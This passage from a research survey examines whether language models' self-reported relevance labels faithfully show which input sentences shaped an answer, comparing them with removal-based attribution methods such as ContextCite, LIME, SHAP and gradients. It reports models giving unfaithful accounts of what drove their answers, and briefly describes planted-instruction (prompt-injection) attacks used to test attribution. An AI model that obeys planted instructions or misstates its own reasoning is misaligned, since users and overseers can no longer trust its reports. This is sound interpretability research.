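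Two studies measure relevance labels, but for passages found by a search engine. These labels rate how well a passage answers a query. No model answers the query, so the labels can't show which passages influenced an answer. In *A Human-AI Comparative Analysis of Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Relevance Judgment*, Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025) had people and language models write labelling prompts from the same guidelines. They kept 72 prompts and tested them on three models at temperature zero. They conclude that yes/no labels are less sensitive to the prompt than labels on a four-point scale, but some of their figures suggest the opposite. When GPT-4o used yes/no prompts written by people, its kappa with the official human labels averaged 0.27, with a standard deviation of about 0.31 across prompts. On the four-point scale, the standard deviation was about 0.03.

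These figures measure agreement with people, so two prompts could score the same and still lead a model to label different passages as relevant. The prompts were also written independently, not as paraphrases of each other, and may have set different thresholds for relevance.

*LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues, 2024) shows how far such a threshold can move. GPT-4 labelled 53% of passages relevant with a basic prompt, 31% when the prompt also asked for an explanation, and 57% when it asked how useful the passage would be for a report. Human judges had marked 33% as relevant. GPT-4o's rate varied less, from 32% to 41%.

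In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) asked three models to decide whether two database records described the same thing and to score how much each field or word had contributed to the decision. They compared a plain instruction, a prompt with ten worked examples and a prompt for step-by-step reasoning, and they describe the resulting explanations as "often unstable". But each prompt requested the decision and the scores together, so a different prompt could have changed how the model decided as well as how it described the decision.

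### Reversed questions

Ahn and Yin (2025), in *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency*, asked six models which of several answers to a question were correct and, in a separate prompt, which were incorrect. The models judged answer options, not sentences of their input, but the same test would work for relevance labels.

To score a conflict, Ahn and Yin remove the options the model named as incorrect from the full list and compare the rest with the options it named as correct. The inconsistency is 1 minus the F1 score between these two sets. In one example with options A to E, GPT-4 first named C as the correct answer and then named C, D and E as incorrect. The second reply leaves A and B, which don't overlap with C, so the inconsistency is 1, the maximum.

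Averaged over three datasets, inconsistency ranged from 40% for GPT-4 to 80% for Llama-3-8B. Repetition and rewording barely changed the rate, so the inconsistency is systematic. On one set of mathematics problems, GPT-4's rate averaged 38.7% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and ranged from 37.2% to 38.8% across different wordings.

Part of the inconsistency seems to come from trouble with negation. Across the six models, inconsistency correlated at 0.67 with the error rate on a separate negation test, and GPT-4 became more consistent when the prompt explained what "incorrect options" meant. A model that gives conflicting labels when asked for the irrelevant sentences instead of the relevant ones may likewise have misread the question. Anyone running this test should tell the model that every sentence it doesn't list as irrelevant will count as relevant.

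### What a majority vote repairs

A majority vote works well when errors are random and uncommon. If each run has an independent 20% chance of mislabelling a sentence as relevant or irrelevant, a majority of three runs is wrong 10.4% of the time and a majority of five 5.8%. If each run has a 60% chance of error, these error rates rise to 64.8% and 68.3%. Voting selects the label that the model gives most often, whether or not it is right. With three possible labels, there may be no majority, since the three runs that Hao and colleagues used for GPT-4o's sentence labels could all differ.

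Alaofi and colleagues found a bias that would probably recur across repeated runs. They inserted search queries into strings of 100 random words, and GPT-4, given the basic prompt, labelled about 26% of these passages perfectly relevant. The researchers did not repeat the requests, but if the model mislabels the same passages each time, a vote across runs will not correct the error. Similarly, if the woman's history mentioned that her brother had donated a kidney, every run might mark that sentence because the question contains the word "kidney", even if deleting the sentence would not change the answer.

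Answers to differently worded requests may share fewer errors than answers to the same request repeated. GPT-4 made the mistake with random words less often under the other two prompts. Subasic and colleagues found that combining grades from several wordings made them more robust. A selective version kept 86% of the benefit while using about twice the compute of a single prompt, instead of five times. Ahn and Yin accepted an answer only if GPT-4's responses to both the direct and the reversed question supported it. This raised accuracy on one mathematics test to 82.0%, compared with 79.5% for a vote over repeated attempts, though Llama-3-8B gained almost nothing from the method.

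A bias can persist even when the wording changes. When Alaofi and colleagues inserted the queries into ordinary irrelevant passages, GPT-4 mislabelled more of these passages than of the random strings, usually as slightly relevant.

### Consistency and faithfulness

Perfect consistency is not evidence of faithfulness, because a model can use both the dipstick result and the old blood count but mark only the dipstick result every time. Repeated failure can also look like consistency. Ahn and Yin found that some open models varied little between runs because they repeatedly returned empty or invalid replies.

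Consistency doesn't guarantee agreement with experts either. In the study by Stadler and colleagues, when Claude was given only instructions, its scores had a kappa of 1.00 between runs but matched the experts' scores only 59% of the time. Mistral Large had a kappa of 0.66 and matched them 76% of the time.

Pawar and colleagues chose the fixed list of factor names because it made the reports more repeatable, but they warn that this does not make them accurate. In the adviser task, the model named three factors in each response. In 57.6% of responses, changing a factor it had not named altered its choice more often than changing at least one of the three it had named.

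Inconsistent labels, however, prove that some labels are wrong if the answer is fixed. In the woman's case, deleting the old blood count either changes the answer "kidney" or does not. If the model labels that sentence as influential in one run and not influential in another, one of the two labels must be wrong. The two runs in the ten-sentence example disagree on two sentences, so at least two of their twenty labels are unfaithful. If five runs split three to two on a sentence, at least two of those five labels are unfaithful. These are minimums, because labels on which all runs agree may also be wrong.

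This reasoning requires yes/no labels and one definition of influence. If two sentences are equally influential and the user asks for only one, the model can name a different sentence on each run and be right both times. Rewording the request may also change its meaning from which sentences the model used to which ones matter to the question, and the correct labels may then differ. At higher temperatures, deleting a sentence may change the answer on some runs and not others, so the tester has to decide how often the answer must change for the sentence to count as influential. When two labels clearly conflict, someone has to delete the sentence and run the model again to find out which label is wrong, because repeating the request can't show this.

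## Measuring which input changed the answer

A removal test runs the model again without a piece of its input to see whether the answer changes. Researchers judge self-reported labels against the results of these tests, or against estimates of those results. Both the tests and the estimates have faults, so a label that disagrees with them isn't always wrong.

### Removing one sentence

A tester who has the model's original answer doesn't need a new one. Software can feed the model the shortened case followed by the old answer and read off the probability of each token. For a text C, a question Q and a response R, the leave-one-out score of sentence sᵢ is the fall in the response's log-probability:

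Δᵢ = log p(R | C, Q) − log p(R | C without sᵢ, Q)

The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and logarithms turn that product into a sum. They also make the score depend on ratios, so a fall from 0.70 to 0.35 counts the same as a fall from 0.02 to 0.01.

The table applies the formula to the case of the woman with a urinary infection, using invented probabilities. "Kidney" and "bladder" are the only possible answers, so the answer changes when the probability of "kidney" falls below 0.50.

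| Sentence removed | Probability of "kidney" | Answer | Score Δ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.70 | kidney | |
| 1. Burning and frequent urination | 0.68 | kidney | 0.03 |
| 2. No fever, side pain or vomiting | 0.85 | kidney | −0.19 |
| 3. Dipstick result | 0.65 | kidney | 0.07 |
| 4. Old blood count | 0.20 | bladder | 1.25 |

Sentence 2 has a negative score because it made "kidney" less likely. It affected the probability without changing the answer, so whether it counts as influential depends on the tester's threshold. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) count a sentence as relevant if removing it changes the probability of the response by a factor of at least two. By that rule, only the old blood count is relevant here.

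The score also depends on the exact wording of the response. If deleting a sentence makes the model prefer "pyelonephritis", the medical name for a kidney infection, the probability of "kidney infection" falls although the diagnosis is the same. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) instead calls a segment important if it helps the model answer correctly. That avoids the wording problem, but the old blood count would then count as unimportant, because it led the model to a wrong answer.

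### ContextCite

Leave-one-out needs one model run per sentence. In one of the datasets used by Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, the contexts are Wikipedia articles with 166 sentences on average and 872 in the longest. Their method, ContextCite, removes many sentences at once and works out afterward which removals mattered:

1. Split the text into d sentences.
2. Draw n random subsets, keeping each sentence with probability ½. Write each subset as a list v of ones (kept) and zeros (removed).
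3. For each subset, record the probability f(v) of the original response and convert it to a logit, g(v) = log[f(v) / (1 − f(v))]. Probabilities stop at 0 and 1, but logits have no limits, which makes them easier to fit with a straight line.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the logit as b + w·v, where b is a constant and w holds one weight per sentence.
5. Read each weight as that sentence's score.

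The fitting procedure, called LASSO, chooses w and b to minimise

(1/2n) Σᵢ (g(vᵢ) − b − w·vᵢ)² + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

The first term penalises wrong predictions. The second penalises large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues always set λ to 0.01.

In the patient's case, removing the old blood count lowers the logit of "kidney" by 2.23, and removing the sentence about fever raises it by 0.89. In a linear model, these effects add up. The logit starts at 0.85, so removing both sentences should bring it to about −0.5, a probability of 38%. If the language model's actual probability is far from that, the two sentences interact and the linear model's weights are misleading.

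ContextCite can use fewer runs than there are sentences, and in one example 32 subsets were enough for a text of 98 sentences. This works because most sentences don't matter to any one statement. In 95% of cases, the number of relevant sentences was at most 11 for summaries of news articles and at most 6 for questions about Wikipedia articles. If k of d sentences matter, the number of runs needed grows only in proportion to k log d. Using so few runs fails when many sentences matter. *Tokengeist* (2026), on tracing the sources of statements in long conversations, describes the fit as underdetermined, since a typical conversation had 77 sentences and the researchers used 64 subsets. With more unknown weights than measurements, many sets of weights fit equally well, and the penalty picks one with few non-zero weights whether or not the true weights are mostly zero.

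With 32 subsets, an attribution takes about 32 times as much compute as the original response. The subsets can be run in parallel, and the same runs work for every statement in the response.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues tested the scores by removing the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measuring how far the log-probability of the response fell. They also removed random sets of sentences and checked whether the scores predicted which removals would lower it most, using a rank correlation called the linear datamodeling score. On three datasets and two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, ContextCite with 32 subsets matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and a measure of semantic similarity.

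Both evaluations rely on removal, so they can show that ContextCite predicts the results of removal tests, but not that removal is the right standard. Planted instructions provide a more independent check because the researchers know what should have changed the response. On Llama-3-8B, ContextCite ranked the planted text first in 90 of 91 successful attacks. In two small sets of attacks on Phi-3-mini, it did so for 90% of the handwritten attacks and 85% of the automatically optimised ones. The paper's main text gives a rate above 95% for both kinds of attack, which doesn't reflect the lower Phi-3-mini results.

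One of the apparent misses may have been correct. Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about Tupper Lake in New York, and ContextCite gave the top score to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire, not to the planted text. The model also refused when the planted text was absent, so the sentence about the protester probably caused the refusal.

### Other attribution methods

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is older than ContextCite and works in much the same way. It removes random parts of an input, records a classifier's output and fits a sparse linear model. LIME gives more weight to altered inputs that are close to the original, so its scores describe the effect of removing small amounts of the input, while ContextCite weights all altered inputs equally. Both methods need only the model's output scores, and both return a positive or negative number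 for each part of the input.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Imagine adding the sentences one at a time in every possible order. A sentence's Shapley value is the average change in the output at the moment it joins. Exact values require every subset, which means 16 runs for four sentences and over a million for twenty. Kernel SHAP estimates them with a LIME-style fit in which a subset with m of d sentences gets the weight

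(d − 1) / [(number of subsets of size m) × m × (d − m)]

With four sentences, subsets of one or three get a weight of 0.25 and subsets of two get 0.125. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues compared this weighting with ContextCite's equal weighting, which found more influential sentences, especially with few runs.

Gradient saliency scores the input without removing any of it. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, and the gradient measures how much the response's log-probability would change if those numbers shifted slightly. Adding up the gradient's absolute values gives a score for each token or sentence. The tester needs the model's weights and one backward pass, a calculation that runs through the network in reverse. Because absolute values drop the sign, the score can't distinguish a sentence that supports "kidney" from one that opposes it. The score also describes the effect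 of a tiny change, so it may not predict the effect of deleting a whole sentence.

A language model contains many attention heads, components that each assign a weight to every earlier token to set how much information to take from it. The simplest method averages these weights across all heads. This takes almost no extra computation, because the model already calculates the weights when it runs. The method came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini.

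Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, suspected that averaging fails because only some heads carry useful information. In their example, Phi-3.5-mini reports the length of a kicker's shortest field goal. One head attends to the three distances in the text, while others attend to unrelated words. Their method, AT2, learns a coefficient θ for each head and scores a sentence as

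score = Σ θₕ × (attention of head h to the sentence)

Training AT2 means choosing coefficients that predict the effects of random removals. This took about 64,000 model runs (2,000 examples with 32 removals each), but it has to be done only once for each model. After that, scoring a response takes less than half the time of one run. AT2 performed about as well as a separate ContextCite-style fit with many removals for each response, even when its training examples came from a general dataset instead of the task being tested. It still needs access to the model's internals, which providers of closed models do not normally give.

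*Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) presents MIRAGE, a method that first identifies which words of the answer depend on the supplied documents. For each token of the answer, it compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without the documents. If they differ enough, MIRAGE finds the token that would have been most likely without the documents. It then uses gradients to find the words in the documents that raise the probability of the actual token relative to this alternative, and it cites the documents that contain them. In the reply "kidney infection", "kidney" would probably pass the first step and "infection" might not, because the question alone makes "infection" likely.

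The best version of MIRAGE agreed with human annotators on 86.7% of items, compared with 84.2% for a separate large model that checks whether a document supports a statement. But the annotators judged whether the documents supported the statements, so this agreement measures how plausible MIRAGE's attributions are. Qi and colleagues also had to restrict the test to answers that the model reproduced exactly from the supplied documents, which left 1,144 of 4,720 items.

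The table summarises what each method needs and returns.

| Method | Access to the model | Cost per response | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave-one-out | Probability of the response | One run per sentence | Signed score per sentence |
| ContextCite | Probability of the response | 32 runs or more | Signed score per sentence, many of them zero |
| LIME, Kernel SHAP | Any numerical output | Many runs | Signed score per piece of input |
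| Gradient saliency | Weights | One backward pass | Unsigned score per token |
| Average attention | Attention weights | Almost nothing | Unsigned score per token |
| AT2 | Attention weights | Under half a run, after training | Score per token or sentence |
| MIRAGE | Weights | Runs with and without the documents, plus gradients | Cited documents |

*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that tries to estimate leave-one-out effects with less computation. Instead of deleting tokens, it gradually masks the model's attention to them. It then combines gradients with random directions of masking to estimate the effects of all single-token removals together. For an error of about ε, the number of model evaluations grows in proportion to √log(1/ε)/ε and doesn't depend on the length of the prompt. This guarantee assumes "stability",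 roughly that the complicated joint effects of masking many tokens shrink quickly. Even a perfect estimate would miss the same kinds of influence that leave-one-out misses. The tests so far used Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, and a small retrieval task.

### Scoring a set of marks

A self-report usually marks several sentences, so the tester needs a score for the whole set. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues defined two such scores in *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for models that highlight the evidence for their predictions. Let m(x) be the probability the model assigns to its original answer given the full input x, and let r be the marked part of x.

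comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

A high comprehensiveness score means that removing the marked text makes the answer less likely. A low sufficiency score means that the answer is about as likely with the marked text alone as with the full input, so lower is better. Flip rate, a cruder measure, is the share of cases in which removing the marked text changes the answer.

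The next table scores three possible labels for the patient's case, assuming that the sentences' effects on the logit add up.

| Sentences marked | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Answer flips when they are gone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old blood count | 0.50 | −0.10 | yes |
| Symptoms and missing fever | −0.14 | 0.53 | no |
| All four | 0.39 | 0.00 | yes |

Marking the sentences about the symptoms and the absence of fever, as a doctor would, scores badly on every measure because those sentences did not produce the answer "kidney". Marking every sentence scores reasonably well, so a fair comparison has to fix the number of marked sentences. DeYoung and colleagues removed the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens and averaged the results. They also reported scores for randomly chosen tokens, which show how much of the effect comes just from the number of tokens removed.

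Flip rate needs only the model's answers, so it works with closed models that don't reveal probabilities. But it can mislead near the point where the answer changes. With two possible answers, a fall in the original answer's probability from 0.95 to 0.55 leaves the answer unchanged, while a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as a flip.

### When two sentences do the same work

Suppose the woman's file also contains an old discharge letter that repeats the blood count of 31,000. If we delete either copy, the model still answers "kidney" because the other copy remains, so both copies get a leave-one-out score near zero. If we delete both, the model answers "bladder". A label that marks one copy as highly relevant would fail a leave-one-out test, even though the blood count decided the answer.

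Random subsets do better because they sometimes remove both copies. Let c be the full effect of the blood count on the logit. With enough subsets, and ignoring the penalty, a sentence's ContextCite weight is the average logit with the sentence minus the average without it. Removing the first copy removes the count from the input only when the second is also absent, which happens in half the subsets, so each copy gets a weight of c/2. With five copies, removing one matters only if the other four are also absent, which happens in one subset out of sixteen. Each copy then gets c/16, which the penalty may shrink to zero, whereas Shapley values would give each c/5. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues expected this kind of problem when many sources contain the same information.

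Now suppose the woman's file instead contains two sentences that matter only together. One is a ward note reporting a kidney infection in the patient in bed 4, and the other states that the woman is in bed 4. If either is missing, the model answers "bladder". Leave-one-out gives each sentence the full effect, c, so the two scores add up to twice the real total. With random subsets, each sentence has an effect only when the other is present, which is half the time, so each again gets c/2.

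| | Score from removing one sentence | ContextCite weight | Shapley value | Effect of removing both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Either sentence is enough | 0 | c/2 | c/2 | c |
| Both sentences are needed | c | c/2 | c/2 | c |

ContextCite and SHAP therefore give the same scores to opposite situations. To distinguish these situations, a tester has to remove the sentences both one at a time and together. A forty-sentence history has 780 pairs, but testing only pairs of sentences with substantial weights would reduce the work. The tester can also set aside a few random subsets of sentences and check whether the linear model predicts the results for them, as Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues suggest.

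Researchers disagree about how duplicates should share credit. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), on systems of cooperating AI agents, holds that identical agents should get equal credit, and criticises leave-one-out for giving them none. In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues want repetition to get no credit. They score each piece of text by the information it adds once everything else is known. In their example, A and B both tell a traveller to turn left, and they say A should get most of the credit and B almost none. But their proof gives exact duplicates zero each, so if B merely repeated A, neither would get any credit.

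A sentence can also repeat something the model learned in training. Trinh and colleagues give the example of software documentation that correctly states how a command works in an older version. If the model already knows this, removing the sentence changes nothing and its score is near zero. Trinh and colleagues trained models on some of the facts in their test documents and found that the ranking of the documents' segments changed. For Llama 3 8B, the overlap between rankings before and after training was only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical. They regard this change as a fault of the methods. But if influence means the effect of removing a segment, it falls when the model can answer from memory, so the scores should change.

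A sentence may have contributed to the computation even if removing it would not change the answer. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) used a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal state, to tell whether an answer came from the prompt or from memory. When either source would have been enough to produce the answer, the probe attributed 87.1% of answers to the prompt. Removing the relevant passage might not have changed those answers, though a probe can also be wrong about where an answer came from.

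### Reasoning that hides its source

Models often write several statements before the final answer, and a later statement can depend on the input only through an earlier one. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues give the example "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." To score the source text's influence on the second sentence, ContextCite removes parts of the source but leaves "He was born in 1990" in place. The model can still work out the age, so the source appears to have no influence.

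The same could happen if a model wrote "a count of 31,000 suggests a serious infection" before it answered "kidney". With that reasoning held fixed, deleting the old blood count from the file might barely change the probability of "kidney". One remedy is to let the model write its reasoning again from the shortened file, though the new reasoning may differ by chance. Another is to trace the answer to the reasoning and then the reasoning to the file. In *Tokengeist*, recursive tracing of this kind improved ContextCite's results on every measure for every model tested.

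### Inputs that no longer make sense

Deleting a sentence can change the meaning of those that remain. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues give this example: "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the middle sentence, "he" refers to John instead of Charlie. If the woman's file said "it returned to normal within a month" about the old blood count, deleting the count would make "it" refer to the dipstick result. Any change in the answer might then come from this new, false statement.

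Some researchers therefore leave the text in place and block the model's attention to it. This keeps every token in its position, but it creates an internal state that may never have occurred in training. A tester can also edit the sentence, for example by changing 31,000 to a normal count of 7,000. The file stays readable, but the edit tests a different claim, that the answer depended on the count's value and not merely on its presence.

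A model can behave differently on damaged inputs for reasons unrelated to its original decision. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) demonstrates this by adding a program that recognises shortened inputs and changes the predictions only for those. On a dataset of clinical trials, LIME's comprehensiveness score rose from 0.16 to 0.66, while the F1 score for predictions on full inputs stayed at 58.2. Even the comprehensiveness score for random highlights rose from 0.05 to 0.65. Ordinary models don't contain such a program, but the experiment shows that these scores can rise without the explanations improving.

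### When methods disagree

Attribution methods can give different results for the same model and input. DeYoung and colleagues applied three methods to one reading comprehension model. LIME scored 0.213 for comprehensiveness, gradients 0.077 and attention 0.036, compared with 0.029 for random scores. Yet attention agreed with human marks better than LIME did, and the same pattern appeared on movie reviews. These were small models from 2019, but the same conflict between plausibility and faithfulness could mislead anyone who picks an attribution method because its highlights look sensible.

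The ranking of newer methods also depends on how many segments the tester removes. Trinh and colleagues compared ContextCite with TracLLM, which combines a search through long texts with leave-one-out scores. Their measure combined how much of the accuracy gained from the documents remained with only the top segments and how much was lost without them. For Llama 3 8B, TracLLM scored 0.61 and ContextCite 0.38 when they used only the top segment. With the top three, TracLLM scored 0.53 and ContextCite 0.56.

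These methods disagree partly because they measure different things. Gradients measure the effect of a tiny change to the full text, leave-one-out measures the effect of removing one sentence, and ContextCite averages effects over versions of the text with about half the sentences missing. A self-report could match one of these and conflict with the others.

### What a mismatch proves

The clearest mismatch is when the model fails to report an input that influenced its answer. If it labels the old blood count irrelevant to its answer, but deleting that sentence reliably changes "kidney" to "bladder", the label is unfaithful, provided the tester asked what influenced the answer and not what matters to the diagnosis. The evidence is stronger if changing the count to 7,000 has the same effect, because that edit leaves no gap in the text that could explain the result.

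A false attribution is harder to prove. If the model marks the dipstick result and deleting it doesn't change the answer, another sentence may give the same information, or the model may know enough to answer without it. The tester should next remove all the marked sentences together, along with any that repeat them, and then try the marked sentences alone. If the model still answers "kidney" after the removal, but doesn't when given only the marked sentences, little evidence remains that they mattered. If the marked sentences alone do lead to "kidney", it would be a mistake to call the label false, because they may be one of several sufficient reasons for the answer.

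If a model's label conflicts with attention, gradients or one ContextCite fit, that is only a reason to investigate, since any of these may mispredict the effect of removing a sentence. Testing the disputed sentence by deleting it takes one more run, far fewer than the 32 used to produce the ContextCite score.

Even when a model's relevance label is proven not to match the input it used, removal tests can't explain why, because they measure how the answer depends on the input and not how the model produced the label.

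## Self-reports and attribution methods compared on the same model

To compare a self-report directly with an attribution method, researchers apply both to the same model and inputs, remove the words each one picks out, and check which removals change more answers. The comparisons from 2023 and 2024 used models that are now obsolete, so their figures are only of historical interest. Their methods are still relevant because each study exposed a flaw that would also undermine a comparison on a current model.

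### ChatGPT's word scores

In 2023, Huang and colleagues gave ChatGPT 100 short film reviews and asked it to classify each as positive or negative, state its confidence from 0 to 1, and score every word. They compared its word scores with those from LIME and from occlusion, which is leave-one-out applied to single words. The researchers could not see ChatGPT's probabilities, so both attribution methods relied on its stated confidence, which is also a self-report.

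The table shows the results when ChatGPT answered before scoring the words.

| Measure | Occlusion | LIME | ChatGPT's scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Reviews that flip without the top word | 14% | 10% | 7% |
| Share of words to remove before a flip (lower is better) | 64% | 56% | 56% |

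Huang and colleagues conclude that the self-reports perform about as well as the other methods and could be a substitute for LIME that takes less computation. LIME needed an average of 183 altered versions of a review and took about 20 minutes per explanation, while ChatGPT produced its scores along with the answer.

The three methods did about equally well on the tests but differed strongly in which words they marked as important. Huang and colleagues suggest that either the tests can't distinguish good explanations from bad ones, or all three methods are mediocre and a better one exists.

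There is good evidence that the tests were too coarse, so "on par" may only mean that they couldn't separate the methods. Reviews averaged 18.2 words, but ChatGPT used an average of only 5.7 different scores per review when it answered first and 2.7 when it scored the words first. Deleting a single word left its stated confidence unchanged for 54.5% of words when it answered first and 82.6% when it scored the words first. One review called a film "one of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever", and ChatGPT's confidence that it was positive was 0.90. After the researchers deleted "ever", "greatest" and both descriptions of the genre, it was still 0.80. Occlusion gives words a score of zero or close to it when deleting them barely changes the confidence, and the test removes tied words in random order. The published results also don't include a comparison with randomly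 chosen words, so we can't tell whether a comprehensiveness of 0.27 is good.

Worked examples did not fix the coarse scores. When Huang and colleagues included examples with finely graded scores, ChatGPT copied the values for particular words. In one printed reply, "great" gets 0.825 and "the" gets 0.033, exactly as in the examples. Asking for scores also lowered accuracy. ChatGPT classified 92% of the reviews correctly when it only had to classify them, 88% when it also scored the words afterward, and 85% when it scored them first.

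### Checks that need only the model's answers

Madsen and colleagues (2024) asked for explanations instead of numerical scores, choosing kinds that they could test by giving the model an altered text in a new conversation. A model could list the words essential for classifying the text, return the text with those words blacked out, or edit the text so that its own answer would change. The model could answer "unknown" when classifying, and a list or redaction passed if it could no longer classify the text. An edit passed if the model gave the requested new answer. The researchers call this a self-consistency check because it tests whether a model's explanation agrees with its behaviour, not whether its labels stay the same across repeated requests.

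The tests covered five models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on film reviews, two sets of multiple-choice questions about stories, and an entailment task, which asks whether one text follows from another. On the film reviews, the most faithful form of explanation was edits for Llama 2, word lists for Mistral and redactions for the larger Falcon model. The best form also depended on the task. The largest Llama 2 model's edits were faithful only on the reviews, and its word lists were faithful only on the entailment task and the simpler set of stories.

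Madsen and colleagues explain only part of this variation. The simpler stories contain two relevant words per question, a person and a place, so a complete list is easy to write. Reviews are probably harder because they repeat their verdict. If a list omits one "awful", the model can still classify the review from that word, so the whole list fails. Editing is probably harder for stories, because the edit has to lead to one particular new answer out of several, while an edit to a review only has to reverse its tone.

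Differences between models may partly reflect how readily they answer "unknown". A model that always guesses will fail every test of a word list, even if the list is good. The study doesn't separate this tendency from the quality of the explanations.

The researchers also varied whether the prompts asked what "you" would say or what "a human" would say. This made little difference for the largest Llama 2 model. If the model could consult its own decision process, we might expect the "you" prompts to work better, though the change in wording may have been too small to matter.

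The study includes no attribution method, so it can't show whether one would have done better. It also excludes every case in which the model's original answer was wrong. If a model misclassifies a positive review as negative and is then asked to edit the review to make it negative, it can pass by returning the text unchanged. Excluding these cases prevents such false passes, but it means that the study, like Brandl and Eberle's, doesn't cover wrong answers such as "kidney" in the case of the woman with a urinary infection.

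### When the model ignores its input

*Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues, 2024) compares self-reports with attention and gradients, and keeps the wrong answers in the comparison. It uses two datasets in which people marked the words that justify the correct label. In e-SNLI, the model decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In MedicalBios, it reads a short biography and picks one of five medical occupations.

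One e-SNLI pair reads "Five children playing soccer chase after a ball" and "There are ten children playing." The human annotators marked "five" and "ten". Llama 3 8B listed "children" and "playing", and GPT-4 Turbo listed "children" and "ten".

Before the researchers trained the models on these tasks, the removal tests were almost uninformative on e-SNLI. Masking every word of both sentences changed only 2.3% of Mistral's answers and 0.3% of Llama 2's. The models gave nearly every pair the same label, and their accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. In one example, gradients for Llama 2 put most of the weight on the word "entailment" in the instructions and very little on the two sentences. When the researchers masked the instructions as well, the share of answers that changed rose to as much as 100%.

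Flip rate can't rank explanations when a model gives nearly the same answer to every input. Mistral's rate was between 1 and 4% whether the researchers masked self-reported words, gradient-chosen words, human-chosen words or random ones. Any list of words from the sentences was unfaithful, including the self-reported ones. Similarly, if a model answered "kidney" for every patient, "irrelevant" would be the only faithful label for any sentence in the woman's case.

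When asked to justify the correct label, Llama 2 chose words that matched the human marks with an F1 score of 0.47 to 0.51, compared with 0.27 for random words and about 0.55 for GPT-4 Turbo's. It could pick out words that people considered important even though its own answers barely depended on the sentences. It therefore helps to mask the whole input before running a removal test, because if hardly any answers change, masking part of it won't reveal much.

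To fix the problem, Fayyaz and colleagues fine-tuned the three open models (trained them further) on the classification tasks, using data that contained the correct labels but no marked words. Afterward, masking both sentences changed 66% of Mistral's answers on e-SNLI, 63% of Llama 2's and 77% of Llama 3's. The results therefore describe specially trained classifiers, not the chatbots people use. The training doesn't seem to have made Llama 2's lists worse, though. Across the prompts, their agreement with the human marks on e-SNLI changed by no more than 2.3 points.

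### Equal numbers of words

The number of masked words had a large effect on the results. When Llama 3 could list as many words as it liked, masking them changed 72% of its answers on e-SNLI. When the researchers limited the list to the number of words that people had marked, masking changed 51% with the same prompt. Masking words chosen by gradients, under the same limit, changed 55 to 56%. Without a common limit, the self-reports would have seemed better than the gradients.

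The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B in the first version of the study. The ranges cover two prompts and two gradient methods. The researchers measured agreement with people before fine-tuning and flip rates after it.

| Words chosen by | e-SNLI, F1 with human marks | e-SNLI, flip rate | MedicalBios, F1 with human marks | MedicalBios, flip rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model's self-report | 0.42–0.45 | 47–51% | 0.58–0.59 | 16% |
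| Gradients | 0.40–0.45 | 55–56% | 0.36–0.39 | 14–15% |
| People | – | 62% | – | 24% |
| Chance | 0.27 | 37% | 0.22 | 6% |

On e-SNLI, gradients beat self-reports by 4 to 9 percentage points. The test set had 300 pairs, so the smallest gap comes from only 13 pairs. The self-reports still contain information, since the words they selected flipped 10 to 14 points more answers than random words did, compared with 18 to 19 points more for the words selected by gradients.

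On MedicalBios, the gap disappears. Biographies probably repeat the evidence for an occupation, so masking a few words leaves plenty of it, whichever method chose the words. With only about 100 biographies, a difference of one or two points could easily be chance.

Results for the other two models are also mixed. For Mistral on e-SNLI, gradients reached 45 to 53% and self-reports 37 to 40%. For Llama 2, gradients reached 53 to 55% and self-reports 50 to 55%, but attention did better than both, at 61%.

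Words chosen by human annotators who had never seen the models flipped more answers than the words the models reported using. This held for all three models on both datasets. Fine-tuning on correct labels may have taught the models to rely on the same words as people. If so, their self-reports did not reflect the change.

Some of the self-reports' disadvantage may come from poor counting. The limit prevented a model from masking too many words, but, as Fayyaz and colleagues acknowledge, a list could still be too short or include words that weren't in the text. The self-report then masks fewer words than the gradients do, which lowers its flip rate regardless of how well the model knows which words were influential.

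A revised version from October 2024 adds a third dataset, FEVER, which tests checking claims against evidence, along with new prompts and longer fine-tuning. The gap between self-reports and attribution is wider in this version. For Llama 3 on e-SNLI, self-reported words changed 22% of answers, gradient-chosen words 45 to 46%, human-chosen words 51% and random words 28%. In the first version, self-reports generally matched the human marks better than attribution did, but in the revised version, attribution mostly matched them better.

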